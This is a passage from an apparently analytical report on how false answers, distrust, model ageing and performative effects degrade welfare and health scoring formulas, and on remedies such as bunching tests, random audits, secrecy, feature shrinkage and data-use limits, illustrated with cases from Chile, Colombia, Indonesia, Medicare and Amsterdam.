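The example so far assumes that the agency can measure the true outcome each time it refits the model. It can't if people give the same false answers in the survey that supplies the labels. In the first round of the example, reports and labels would then both equal x + h. Refitting would return a weight of 1 and explain 100 per cent of the variation in the labels, but the model would still predict x no better than using the average x for everyone. Chile faced a similar risk if, as Razmilic suspected, families gave the national survey the same answers they had given for the benefit card.

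The clearest measurement of how false labels affect a refitted formula comes from honest mistakes. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, used an experiment in Tanzania that randomly assigned about 4,000 households to different ways of measuring their consumption. Some kept diaries, and others reported from memory. The remembered figures leave out a good deal, especially in large households, where one person doesn't know what everyone else has eaten. The researchers fitted one poverty formula to the diaries and another to the remembered figures, then tested both on the same households, using diary data as the truth.

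The two formulas looked about equally accurate, at 72 per cent for the diary formula and 70 per cent for the memory formula. But the memory formula classed 53 per cent of households as poor and the diary formula 39 per cent, so with a fixed budget each payment would be about a quarter smaller under the memory formula. Dietrich and colleagues calculated how much social welfare each formula lost compared with perfect targeting, giving the most weight to mistakes about the poorest. The memory formula lost up to 5 percentage points more. Small households bore most of the loss, because the formula treated large families as poorer than they were, so small ones that consumed just as little were less likely to qualify.

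Nobody in the Tanzanian survey was trying to mislead, and the households received no benefits based on these formulas. Deliberate lies would have the same effect if they were more common in one kind of household. A 2-point fall in accuracy would hardly alarm an agency, so accuracy, the usual measure, is a poor guide to who loses when labels are wrong.

### Ordinary ageing

Models also become less accurate over time even when everybody is honest. Families have children, take in relatives, or sell a cow, and the relation between possessions and poverty changes as goods become cheaper. An agency that blames gaming for all of its model's decline will overestimate gaming.

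Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, measured this ageing with ten years of national surveys from four African countries. With up-to-date data, a typical proxy means test had inclusion and exclusion errors of 42.4 per cent, so a programme with places for the 100 poorest households would give about 42 of them to the wrong households. The error rates rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes usually wait five to eight years to update, by which time roughly 51 to 56 of the 100 places would go to the wrong households. Households had little to gain from lying, because these were general surveys and the test was simulated, so the yearly increase is a reasonable estimate of the effect of ageing alone.

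Aiken and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the decline to out-of-date facts about households and the rest to out-of-date weights. Refitting the formula therefore reverses only about a quarter of the decline unless the agency also visits the households again, and each new visit gives them another chance to hide assets such as a television.

Ageing can also speed up suddenly. In *Shooting a Moving Target*, Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) followed households in Colombia's social registry through the pandemic and tested a formula they had fitted to pre-pandemic data. It missed 30 per cent of households with incomes below the extreme poverty line in 2019 and 35 per cent in 2020. That increase in exclusion error is about what three years of ordinary ageing would add at the African rate, though the two studies define their errors somewhat differently.

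Updating the data on families' possessions hardly helped, because people who lose their jobs don't immediately lose possessions such as refrigerators. A post on the World Bank's data blog makes the same point about estimating poverty from surveys that lack spending data: housing, assets and schooling barely change in a crisis, so more sophisticated models miss the change too. Beuermann and colleagues got better results by adding reports of job losses and other shocks, which raised their measure of social welfare by 12 per cent. Because people can easily invent the loss of an informal job, they assumed that people over-report job losses at rates taken from earlier research, and the gain remained. The result would depend on how many people learned that reporting a lost job could get them a payment.

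Whether strategic decay does more damage than ageing depends on the case. The false television answers in Indonesia would have shrunk a single weight by less than 2 per cent, which is probably trivial beside a year of ageing. In Chile, the benefit card had put at least 2.1 million too many people in the range for the poorest tenth by early 2010. Ageing can't easily explain that excess, because it mostly puts the wrong families in the range and should not more than double the number there. The Nairobi formula lost 23 per cent of its accuracy within weeks of disclosure, much faster than ageing would cause, but this was on a different measure and the formula relied on phone behaviour, which people can change in a day.

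Ageing models and gamed models call for different refitting schedules. Aiken and colleagues weighed the cost of surveys against the money that reaches the wrong households, and recommend that most programmes update both data and formula every one to three years. Their calculation doesn't include what people learn from each round. Couto and colleagues modelled that learning with evolutionary game theory, in which lenders and applicants gradually adopt the strategies that have been working best. In some versions, when lenders readjusted faster, most unqualified applicants ended up faking their information. In another, strict lenders told rejected applicants how to improve. Lenders then relaxed their standards, faking spread, lenders became strict again, applicants went back to real improvement, and the cycle repeated.

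These results come from a model of lending, without data from a real lender, but they give an agency a reason to be careful about fast updates where features are easy to fake. Where the main problem is that the model goes out of date, slow updates leave it inaccurate for longer. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* describes research in Burkina Faso in which a poverty formula at first did better than asking communities to rank their neighbours, but did worse within a year. The communities had put more weight on traits that predicted who would be poor later. Their rankings also became less accurate over time, but more slowly.

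### The loop of distrust

Refitting partly restrains gaming, because a feature that people game loses weight in the new model, which gives them less reason to keep gaming it. Refitting doesn't restrain distrust in this way, and distrust may reinforce itself. People who fear an institution avoid it, so it holds less data on them. Its scores for their group become less reliable and its decisions about them get worse, which gives them and their neighbours more reason to stay away.

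The evidence is strongest for avoidance, and comes from the studies of Medicaid, Secure Communities and the Current Population Survey.

When people drop out of the data, estimates about their group become less reliable. Suppose an agency estimates a group's rate of need, which is really 10 per cent. With 400 records, its estimate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points through chance, and with 100 records by about 3. The agency can see this error and allow for it, but it can't see the bias that arises if the 300 missing people were the neediest. Studies of enforcement don't show how large the effect is on any score in use, because they measured enrolment and did not follow a model.

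Whether worse scores lead to worse decisions depends on how the institution uses them. In the invented health survey, an equal underestimate in both districts cancelled every nurse visit when the agency used a fixed threshold, but did no harm when it only had to pick the needier district. The Utah housing records show that people whose scores were too low were left without help, but they don't show that distrust lowered the scores.

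There is some evidence that poor treatment leads people to disclose less, as with the patients in Worcester whose clinics never followed up and the young Americans who avoided record-keeping institutions after contact with the police. But neither group was responding to an inaccurate score, and most people don't know their score or whether it is wrong. They may react instead to a refusal, a raid or a rumour, which can happen whether the model is good or bad.

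Even if every link in the loop is real, the total loss may level off. Suppose fear first drives off 10 per cent of a group, and the bad decisions that follow each loss cause another half as large. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which adds up to 20 per cent. If each loss led to another of the same size or larger, the group would eventually disappear from the records. As with refitting, the outcome depends on whether the combined response is weaker or stronger than the change that set it off. One weak link, such as a caseworker who overrides bad scores, could be enough to stop the loop.

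### How long distortions last

An agency can wait and refit the model on cleaner data if false answers decline on their own, but otherwise cleaner data may never become available.

| Response | Period observed | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Denied televisions, Indonesia | About 6 and 18 months after the census | Clear at first, gone by the second survey |
| Hidden severe episodes, Denmark | First year of the licence rule | Sharp fall in reports; the study ends there |
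| Avoided benefits after the "public charge" rule, United States | After the government withdrew the rule | Some families still stayed away |
| Altered scores, Colombia | 1998 to 2003 | Grew after officials learned the formula |
| Low scores on the benefit card, Chile | 2006 to 2013 | Rose, most of all after 2009 |
| Extra diagnoses, Medicare Advantage | 2018 to 2026 | Grew under the old model; V28 cut the excess by about half |

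The distortions that lasted offered a continuing reward. Chilean families could ask for a new assessment at any time, Colombian mayors faced another election every few years, and American insurers are paid for diagnoses every year. Indonesian households gained nothing by telling a survey they had no television, but they may still have expected the question to matter. Banerjee and colleagues note that 26 of the 29 asset questions in the 2011 census were repeated word for word in 2015, so a careful household would have kept hiding its television until the next census. People may have forgotten about it.

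Fear seems to outlast the rule that caused it, perhaps because families that have stopped applying are unlikely to learn that the rule has changed. This is an inference from a handful of reports, and the periods in the table are too uneven to estimate how quickly such fear generally fades.

Delaying a refit can help when the false answers are temporary. If an Indonesian agency had fitted its formula to the March 2017 survey instead of the March 2016 one, it would have avoided most of the false television answers but used year-old weights for one more year. By the African estimates, the older weights would have added well under 1 percentage point of error, because old weights account for only about a quarter of the annual decline. In Chile, the same delay would not have helped, because the false answers were still spreading.

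### When the decision changes the outcome

Some models appear to fail or succeed because the decision itself changed the outcome, even though nobody withheld information, lied or gamed the system, and every record is accurate.

Suppose a hospital has 100 similar patients, 40 of whom would be admitted next year if it did nothing. Nurse visits halve that risk, and the hospital sends nurses to any group with a predicted risk above 30 per cent. The model predicts 40 per cent, so the hospital sends nurses, and 20 patients are admitted. Refitted on that year's records, the model predicts 20 per cent, so the hospital stops the visits, and the next year 40 patients are admitted. After another refit, the model predicts 40 per cent again. Perdomo and colleagues use a case of this form, in which the outcome flips each time the prediction crosses one-half, as one of their examples to show that a stable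 model may not exist.

The hospital needs to know each patient's risk without the visits, but its current records no longer contain that information. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) separates the effect of introducing a model from the effect of refitting it. It shows that, under certain conditions, an institution can keep estimating what the risk would be without the tool by combining its new records with data from before the tool was introduced. Such a model would still predict 40 per cent while 20 patients were admitted. It would look badly wrong when its predictions were compared with admissions, but it would be the right model for deciding whom to visit.

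A decision can also make a false prediction come true. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges a borrower more interest because its model rates the borrower as risky, and the higher payments make default more likely. Suppose 12 per cent of such borrowers would default at the ordinary rate, but the model predicts 20 per cent, and 20 per cent do default at the higher rate. Refitting would not change the model, because its prediction matches the records. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that models can shape outcomes in this way and still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish from the truth.

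Searching for the most accurate model can make this worse. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate it with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of heads is 70 per cent when the forecast is 50 per cent, and rises by 0.2 points for every point the forecast goes above that. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because the chance of heads is then 75 per cent. But the forecast with the smallest squared error is about 83 per cent, even though the chance of heads is then only about 77 per cent. Its error is smaller because it pushes the coin further from even odds, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. A bank that chose its model in the same way could gain accuracy by overstating the risk of borrowers who were already likely to default.

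## Detecting false data and reducing the reasons to supply it

The usual check on a model is held-out validation, in which the analyst fits the model on some of the records and compares its predictions with the labels in the rest. This shows whether the patterns the model learned hold beyond the records used to fit it. It can't show whether the records are true, because the people in the held-out records dealt with the same offices and had the same reasons to lie or stay silent.

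### What held-out data miss

In this invented example, a clinic tests a model on 1,000 patients held out from training. Of these, 100 had a certain illness, but only 40 told their doctor. The model flags the 40 who told their doctor and 10 who hid the illness. According to the records, it caught every case and raised 10 false alarms. In fact it raised no false alarms and missed half of the cases. An analyst who adjusted the model to remove the apparent false alarms would train it to miss patients who hide their illness.

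Errors in the labels can also let a wrong weight pass a check on held-out data. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that in linear regression, label errors unrelated to the features do little harm, while errors that vary with the features systematically distort predictions. In the invented poverty formula, a motorbike adds 30 to predicted spending. If every household with a motorbike understates its spending by 10 a head in the survey and everyone else answers honestly, refitting lowers that weight to 20. The motorbike owners among the held-out households also understate by 10, so the false weight of 20 passes the check and the true weight of 30 fails it. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) points out that a model fitted to a biased label can also appear to meet a fairness standard, because the measure of fairness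 has inherited the bias.

If people start gaming the features but the labels stay accurate, later records will reveal it, because the model's accuracy falls on new cases. This happened in Nairobi, where the researchers had measured incomes separately. To detect other distortions, an agency must either use a measurement that the scored people had no reason to distort or find a pattern that honestly reported data would not produce.

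### Bunching at a threshold

Economists developed the best-known test of the second kind for studies that compare people just above and just below a cut-off. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, illustrates it with a doctor who plans to give a drug to the patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in room B. If the patients find out, more of them will choose room A. The test uses only the scores and the threshold, and checks for a sudden jump in the number of people at the threshold. McCrary found no jump at 50 per cent in elections to the US House of Representatives, where no candidate controls the exact vote, but strong evidence of one in votes on bills, where members can make deals beforehand. A jump of this kind exposed the altered SISBEN scores in Colombia.

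A recent version by Firmin (2026), in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, is simple enough to do by hand. The analyst takes the same number of people nearest the threshold on each side, measures how far each group stretches, and calculates

T = stretch below / (stretch below + stretch above)

If people are equally dense on both sides of the cutoff, T is close to one-half. Suppose a benefit goes to families with scores below 47. The 30 nearest families below the line have scores down to 46.8, and the 30 nearest above it have scores up to 47.4. Then T = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33. With 30 families on each side, unmanipulated data would give a value between about 0.375 and 0.625 in 95 cases out of 100. Because 0.33 is outside that range, the analyst would suspect manipulation.

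Older versions of the test assume that the number of people changes smoothly on each side of the threshold, and they work badly if there are spikes or kinks near it. Poverty formulas can easily produce these, because many families give the same combination of answers. Firmin's version assumes much less, but the analyst still has to decide how many people to include. In one difficult simulation, Firmin's rule of thumb for choosing this number led the test to report manipulation in 61.6 per cent of data sets that had none, when the target was 5 per cent. Including fewer people reduces false alarms but makes real manipulation harder to detect.

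Many scores are also whole numbers, with many people tied at each value. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) proposes a test for such scores based on how often each leading digit occurs in many natural sets of numbers. That pattern holds mainly for figures that vary enormously in size, so the test would be of little use for a short questionnaire. For programmes with more than one criterion, such as limits on income and assets, *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) checks whether, at every point along the boundary, about half of the nearest cases lie on each side.

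All these tests miss manipulation that moves equal numbers of people across the cutoff in each direction. McCrary imagines teachers who lower the marks of pupils who would benefit from summer school and raise the marks of an equal number who would not. The number of pupils on each side of the pass mark stays the same, so no jump appears. The tests would also miss a mayor who moved ten supporters below the poverty line and ten opponents above it.

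The test can also miss large lies. A typical Chilean family that left out its main earner dropped by more than 6,000 points, so its score landed far below the cutoff. The test doesn't work for Medicare Advantage payments, which have no threshold for anyone to bunch under. Nor can it detect distrust, because people who stay away out of fear seldom know their score.

### A second source

To detect false data, the agency needs a second measurement of the same people, or at least of the same population, from a source that the incentive doesn't affect. An anonymous questionnaire exposed hidden diabetic episodes, payrolls exposed missing survey respondents, and shops' sales figures exposed televisions that people had denied owning. A gap between the two measurements suggests false data, although different definitions or dates can also cause one.

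Two sources can agree because both are wrong in the same way, as Chile's benefit card and national survey may have been. They can also miss the same people. Statisticians estimate the size of a hidden population by multiplying the lengths of two lists and dividing by the number of names on both. Suppose 1,000 poor families live in a town, and 250 of them avoid all officials out of fear. The benefit office lists 600 of the rest, the clinic lists 500, and 400 are on both lists. The estimate is 600 × 500 / 400 = 750, which leaves out the 250 families who avoid officials. The method assumes that a family's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other, but fear of officials keeps the same families off both.

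### Random audits and added questions

An audit checks the recorded facts against better evidence, such as a home visit or a medical file. If the agency picks the cases at random, it can also estimate how common false records are. Suppose it audits 400 of 100,000 households and finds false answers in 60. The rate is then about 15 per cent, give or take 3.5 points. The agency can also test the model on the audited households because it knows their true circumstances, which ordinary validation does not establish. If the model decides 80 per cent of those 400 cases correctly, its accuracy for everyone on file is probably between 76 and 84 per cent.

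Audits aimed at suspicious cases catch more false records per visit but can't provide either estimate. Mexico's home visits had this weakness. Random audits have limits too. If auditors recognise only half of the lies, the true rate in the example is 30 per cent, not 15. Cash work may leave no evidence of income for auditors to find, and an audit of claims, like the one behind Britain's fraud estimates, misses people who never claimed.

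Audits are also expensive on a large scale. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) put the American government's spending on Medicare audits at $100.7 million in 2023. Citing MedPAC's 2022 report, they compare this with more than $12 billion a year lost to upcoding, the practice of reporting unjustified diagnoses to increase payment.

An agency can also measure lying by adding a question in some places and not in others, as the Indonesian government did with a question about televisions. It needs to assign the question at random and then compare the answers to a later survey in both sets of places. The method can't detect a lie or a fear that is equally common everywhere, because it doesn't affect the difference between the two sets. The Indonesian study needed about 291,000 households to measure a fall of 1.7 percentage points, so a small agency could detect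 only much larger effects.

### Ranking the people who report

Chang and colleagues suggest a way to choose which intermediaries to audit. In their model, an insurer decides what share of its members to report as having a diagnosis, and picks the share that makes this difference largest:

payment for the reported share − λ × cost of exceeding the true share

Here λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to game, so an insurer with a low λ exaggerates more. The government sees the reported share but not the true one, so a high figure could come from a reluctant insurer with sick members or an aggressive one with healthy members. Chang and colleagues prove that the data give only a minimum value for each λ, and that ranking insurers by this minimum can put them in the wrong order.

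| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| True λ | 10 | 30 |
| Members who have the disease | 5% | 12% |
| Members reported to have it | 10% | 13.7% |
| Minimum λ that the data imply | 5 | 3.7 |
| Share each would report for B's members | 17% | 13.7% |

A exaggerates by 5 points and B by 1.7, but the minimum values make B look worse because B's members are sicker. The last row gives the right order. If two insurers had the same members, the one that reported more disease would have the lower λ. No member is with both insurers at once, so Chang and colleagues use each insurer's records of similar patients to estimate what it would have reported for the same members.

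This ranking depends on strong assumptions:

- All insurers face the same payments and the same basic costs of exaggerating, and they only ever exaggerate upwards.
- The traits used to match patients are recorded truthfully and cover every relevant difference in health between the insurers' members.
- Every kind of patient could be found at every insurer.
- Gaming explains all of the remaining gap, so an insurer whose doctors find more real disease would look like a cheat.

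Reported diagnoses alone can't confirm these assumptions. The second resembles the assumption that insurers dispute in MedPAC's estimates. The method also detects only differences in exaggeration between insurers, so it would find nothing if they all exaggerated equally.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on data they had simulated for 20 reporters to satisfy its assumptions. When patients differed greatly between reporters, the best version put 86 per cent of the five worst offenders among the first seven to audit, compared with 52 per cent for a standard method of finding unusual records. When patients did not differ, it had no clear advantage. Auditing whoever reported the most diagnoses could do worse than picking at random, because the most aggressive reporters sometimes had the healthiest patients.

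The trial on real data provides much weaker evidence. It covered 37,893 people in Medicare and ranked American states, not insurers, by how often patients received a diabetes diagnosis in 2019. States ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, as one would expect. But Chang and colleagues compared the ranking with 104 statistics about the states, and only one of the five strongest positive correlations passed the usual test of significance. With that many comparisons, chance alone would be expected to produce two or three significant positive correlations. They also matched patients partly on their diagnoses from the year before, which doctors could have exaggerated too. They call the analysis exploratory, warn that false accusations could do harm, and recommend running such a ranking alongside existing audits before anyone acts on it.

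### Keeping the formula secret

Keeping a formula secret costs an agency almost nothing, and evidence from Nairobi and Colombia suggests it protects the formula for a while. Secrets tend to come out, though, as they did in Chile. Björkegren and colleagues add that companies usually combine secrecy with regular updates, an approach that fails if a company learns only years later that people gamed its formula. Secrecy also protects better against individual households than against officials or insurers, who can compare thousands of cases.

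Secrecy about scoring harms people who get a wrong decision. Suppose an enumerator records a motorbike that a family doesn't own, the family's score rises from 80 to 110, and the family is refused. If the family knows neither what the enumerator wrote nor that motorbikes count, it cannot tell that the refusal was a mistake. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. An agency could partly meet this requirement by showing each family the facts on its file and which ones counted most, without publishing the weights.

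Even partial disclosure can reveal a formula when people compare what they were told. The invented formula has only four numbers. If the agency's letters stated each family's score, four neighbours could work out all of them: one with none of the listed possessions (60), one with only a television (80), one with only a motorbike (90) and one with only a concrete floor (85). This would take much longer if the letters gave only the decision. An agency could disclose more if its formula, like the robust one in Nairobi, lost less accuracy from disclosure.

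Secrecy may also lead frightened people to withhold harmless facts along with the one that could hurt them. No one has measured this effect well, but it is a reason not to judge secrecy only by how much gaming it prevents.

### Dropping features or shrinking their weights

An agency can drop a feature that is easy to game. V28, the latest payment model for Medicare Advantage, leaves out protein-calorie malnutrition and angina, among other conditions, because they were easy to game. As with Canada's job offers, the agency then loses all the information the feature gave about honest people.

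In theory, an agency that can set each weight separately should never drop a useful feature. In the single-feature example of refitting, the average squared error was (1 − w)² + m²w⁴, where w is the weight and m is how strongly people respond. The first term falls as w rises from zero, while the second, the damage from gaming, is tiny until w is fairly large. Even when people respond very strongly (m = 3), a weight of 0.1 explains 19 per cent of the variance, compared with none if the feature is dropped.

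In practice, agencies seldom set weights this way. They choose a list of features, run a standard regression and perhaps shrink all the weights together. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, ask what an agency should do if those are its only options. The shrinking method they study, ridge regression, adds a penalty for large weights, and one setting controls the penalty for every feature. They show that ranking features by how easy they are to game, and dropping the worst, is generally not the best policy. Whether to drop one depends on three things:

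- *How much the other features already reveal.* If a feature that is harder to game carries nearly the same information, dropping the easy one loses little.
- *How much gaming the removal prevents.*
- *How similar the remaining features are.* A single penalty works well if all of them are about equally easy to game. If some are much easier, the penalty will be too weak for those and too strong for the rest.

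Features that people can easily game may therefore be worth keeping, with smaller weights, if they predict well as a group and are all equally easy to game.

Kaur and colleagues tested their method on simulated Medicare data for 5,000 people. They started with illnesses that patients had reported in a national survey, which insurers did not influence, and added false diagnoses to match the excess that other researchers had found in private plans. The method kept 25 of the 30 conditions in the data. After the simulated insurers responded, its average squared error was about 40 per cent lower than that of a model that kept every condition and only shrank the weights. It also did better than a proposal to drop the ten groups of diagnoses that insurers inflate most, even though it kept the six of those groups that appeared in the data.

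This result comes from a simulation that made the problem easier by having all insurers add the same amount for a given formula, so the gaming raised every prediction equally. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that an agency that knew this amount could subtract it from everyone's payment and lose no accuracy. They argue for shrinking and dropping because an agency rarely knows it. In one of their examples, the ease of gaming could lie anywhere within a fivefold range. An agency that subtracted its best guess had a worst-case excess error of 1.00, compared with 0.64 for one that shrank the weight and subtracted nothing. In a second example, replacing the uncertain feature with a similar one that was harder to game reduced the error to 0.17. Real insurers also differ from one another, as the flat cut in Medicare payments has shown, and such differences damage a formula most.

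Estimators like the Nairobi formula go further and adjust each weight separately, but few agencies have the measurements this requires. Björkegren and colleagues note that gaming can occasionally improve a prediction, if the people an agency wants to find are the ones most willing to make the effort. The agency would then want to keep a feature because people respond to it.

### Checks and penalties

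Checking works when the facts can be verified and money is at stake. Cullen and Nicholas (2026), in *Demand for Privacy from the U.S. Government*, cite research in which verification and enforcement substantially limited false reports made for gain. Kaur and colleagues suggest focusing audits on features that a formula must include by law, since this makes those features harder to game without removing them. They also cite a 2013 study by Paul Niehaus and colleagues, which found that adding poverty criteria can improve a formula on paper but make it harder to enforce.

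A penalty has to be large if checks are rare. Suppose a benefit is worth 600 a year, and a family that lies keeps it unless an audit catches the lie, when it loses the benefit and pays a fine. If the agency audits 2 per cent of families a year, only a fine above 0.98 × 600 / 0.02 = 29,400 would deter a purely calculating family, and no poor household could pay that. If it audits 20 per cent, a fine just above 2,400 is enough. Frequent checks are therefore more practical than harsh penalties, but they require ten times as many visits.

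Penalties for wrong answers put honest families at risk too, because they also make mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 families lie and a tenth of the other 950 make a mistake, which is about the error rate among married couples in Mexico who were asked about a refrigerator. Auditors who checked every family would find 145 wrong answers, 95 of them honest mistakes. If the agency punished every wrong answer, about two-thirds of the families it punished would have been honest.

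Honest families who know this may decide not to apply, though the evidence is indirect. California officials attributed the fall in Medi-Cal enrolment mostly to renewed eligibility checks, and if they are right, some of the people who left may still have been eligible. Frightened people may also comply instead of staying away. Cullen and Nicholas studied the 1940 census, in which refusing to answer was punishable by a fine or prison, although officials did not enforce this. They found that Japanese and Mexican residents became less likely to withhold their income as their risk of persecution rose. A low refusal rate among such groups is therefore not evidence of trust, and people who feel they can't refuse may give false answers.

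### Promises about how data will be used

People who hide a fact because they fear it will be passed on need a reason to believe it won't be. The usual remedy is a law or pledge that limits reuse. According to the National Academies' *Protection of the Confidentiality of Data Providers' Information*, a credible pledge is considered essential for high response rates and accurate answers. Direct tests provide less support for such pledges, and some early experiments even found that privacy assurances made people less willing to answer, perhaps by making them think of the danger.

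*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* found that, under normal survey conditions, telling people the exact risk that someone could identify them did not change their willingness to take part. Describing the harm that could follow had a significant effect, as did the sensitivity of the topic. This suggests that removing the harm, for example by banning the use of hospital records for deportation, may matter more than promising that leaks are unlikely. The experiments concerned surveys and did not test such a ban.

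A private reporting channel can achieve little, as the 1940 American census shows. It was the country's first census to ask about wages, and after a public outcry the Census Bureau let people write the figure on a form and seal it in an envelope. The Bureau printed 15 million forms, and people used about 200,000. Around 2 million wage earners aged 16 to 80 did not tell the enumerator their income, so at most about a tenth of them used the envelope. People withheld most often when their predicted income was unusually high or low, and were also more likely to withhold when their house was worth much more or much less than the enumerator's. Cullen and Nicholas conclude that people mainly feared others in their community learning their income, which a limit on sharing between government departments would not prevent.

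Their study also contains some of the best evidence on how long a breach can matter. In 1924 and 1925, newspapers in some cities published the names and tax payments of high earners under a short-lived law. In the 1940 census, people old enough to have seen the lists were more likely to withhold their income if they lived in counties where newspapers had printed them, especially if they had been to college. Younger people in the same counties hardly differed from those elsewhere. About 15 years later, the breach still seemed to matter to people who could remember it. If that pattern is general, trust returns partly because a new generation replaces the one that was exposed. This was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the counties could explain some of the pattern.

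Trust can fall quickly. *Privacy and Survey Response* (Dallman and Totty, 2025) examines how refusals to take part in the Current Population Survey changed as broadband internet reached different American counties at different times. Refusals rose immediately after broadband arrived and kept rising over the next four years. The national refusal rate rose from 4.0 to 5.5 per cent between 1995 and 2008, and Dallman and Totty estimate that it would have reached only 4.2 per cent without broadband. People who did take part became more reluctant to answer the income question than the age question. Broadband changed much else in people's lives, but other kinds of non-response did not increase, which supports the explanation that people were worried about privacy.

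The government had broken no promise to these people. The internet had made it easier for companies to combine personal data, and people seem to have become more careful about giving their data to anyone. So an agency that keeps its promises can still lose respondents because of what others do.

Legal limits on sharing data last only as long as the law does. In 1940, census staff faced prison for breaching confidentiality, but a 1942 wartime act suspended that protection, and the Census Bureau gave the military information that helped it locate and intern Japanese Americans. The IRS is a current example. ABC News (2026) reported, in *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*, that a Treasury inspector general raised doubts in June 2026 about whether ICE could keep tax data safe. On 1 October, about three weeks after the appeals court upheld the block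 on sharing, *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government wanted tax returns to ask about citizenship.

In focus groups run by DesRoches and colleagues, patients said they would share more if they could approve each transfer of specific information to another clinician, limit their records to the facts they considered relevant, and send their data themselves to clinicians of their choice. The study did not test whether patients given these controls disclose more. The controls would also create gaps in the records, since patients may not know which facts are relevant.

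### When tighter checks keep eligible people away

The remedies for gaming do little for distrust, and some do harm. Giving televisions less weight in the formula won't persuade a family that is afraid of the police to apply, and a promise not to tell the police won't persuade a family that hides its television to get a benefit to admit to it. Limits on reusing data also make checking harder, since the most effective checks on income compare a claim with tax or pension records held by another department.

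The conflict can mislead an agency about its own success. Suppose an agency pays 1,000 families, of whom 100 are ineligible and gamed the form. It starts checking every claim against tax records, which removes 80 of the 100. But 120 eligible families withdraw because they think the tax office will now pass their addresses to immigration officers.

| | Before the checks | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
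| Families paid | 1,000 | 800 |
| Ineligible families paid | 100 | 20 |
| Eligible families who withdrew | 0 | 120 |
| Error rate in an audit of claims | 10% | 2.5% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 100 | 140 |

The audit shows that errors have fallen by three-quarters and the budget has fallen too, but 40 more families now get the wrong outcome. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to leave a poor family without help than to pay one that doesn't qualify.

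An agency can reduce the conflict by limiting what its checks reveal. Instead of sharing whole files, the tax office could tell the benefit office only whether a family's income is above the limit, and the benefit office could leave addresses out of its requests. This would help only if families heard about the arrangement and believed it, and recent events have given immigrants in the United States little reason to believe it.

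The agency can also measure the damage by carrying out random audits before and after the change. In the example, 200 families left, but the audits show only 80 fewer ineligible families, so the other 120 must have been eligible. In reality, families also leave because they find work or move away. An agency that introduced the checks in some districts first could use the others to estimate how many families would have left anyway.

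## What overseers can know when inputs may be dishonest

An agency can compare districts with and without new checks only if it can choose which districts get them and visit families afterwards. Most people who oversee a model have less information. A caseworker sees the file that the model scored, an auditor usually sees the files and the recorded outcomes, and a regulator may see only complaints and the agency's own accuracy figures.

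The same distrust can distort case files, outcome records and appeals. Suppose a woman fears that a housing office will report her to child protection, so she leaves her addiction off the questionnaire. Her file understates her need, she gets a low score, and the office houses somebody else. She sleeps on a friend's sofa and never goes back to a shelter, so the records show no return to homelessness. She doesn't appeal, because she would have to reveal what she hid. The file, the outcome and the lack of an appeal all suggest that the office made the right decision.

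Complaints also reveal only some kinds of mistakes. A family that gets a benefit by hiding its television has no reason to complain. Among people wrongly refused, those who trust the agency least may be the least likely to appeal. If 100 families are wrongly refused in each of two districts, and 30 appeal in one but only 5 in the other, where people are more afraid, wrongful refusals will look one-sixth as common in the second district to an overseer who counts appeals.

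A right of appeal may do little to close that gap. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised trust in AI among benefit recipients. This finding does not show whether recipients would use the right.

### A second reader of the same file

Agencies often have a person review a model's recommendations. How much this adds depends on what the person can see. Suppose an agency should refuse 100 of the applications it receives, and the model and a caseworker would each catch 60 of them if each worked alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, the caseworker would catch 60 per cent of the 40 the model missed, and together they would catch 84.

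Now suppose that 30 of the 100 applicants hid their income so well that nothing in the file shows it. The model and the caseworker still catch 60 each, but all 60 come from the other 70 applications. The caseworker catches about 9 of the 10 detectable cases the model missed, so together they catch 69. Adding more readers could never raise the total above 70, but one bank statement could expose a case they all missed.

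Reviewers can still catch other mistakes, such as a mistyped income or a rule that the model applies badly. They add independent evidence about honesty when they meet the applicant or ask for documents. A reviewer who sees the model's score first may add even less than the example suggests, because people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

### What a random sample adds

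An overseer who can check the facts in a random sample of applications can judge a model much better than one who can't. Suppose a model flags 150 of 1,000 applications, and investigators find that 60 of the 150 are wrong. If nobody checks the other 850, the overseer knows that 40 per cent of the flags were justified, but not how many wrong applications the model missed. The number could be anywhere from zero to 850.

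If the overseer has investigators check a random 100 of the 850 and they find 4 wrong applications, the whole group probably contains about 34. The model would then have caught 60 of 94, or 64 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 87 per cent, but that range is far narrower than 7 to 100 per cent. As with any audit, the estimate leaves out lies that investigators can't recognise and people who never applied.

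An agency has to check some of the cases that its model rates as safe. When ICE's New York office almost stopped releasing people rated as low-risk, it lost most of its evidence of whether those ratings were accurate.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports, based on a city official's figures, that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

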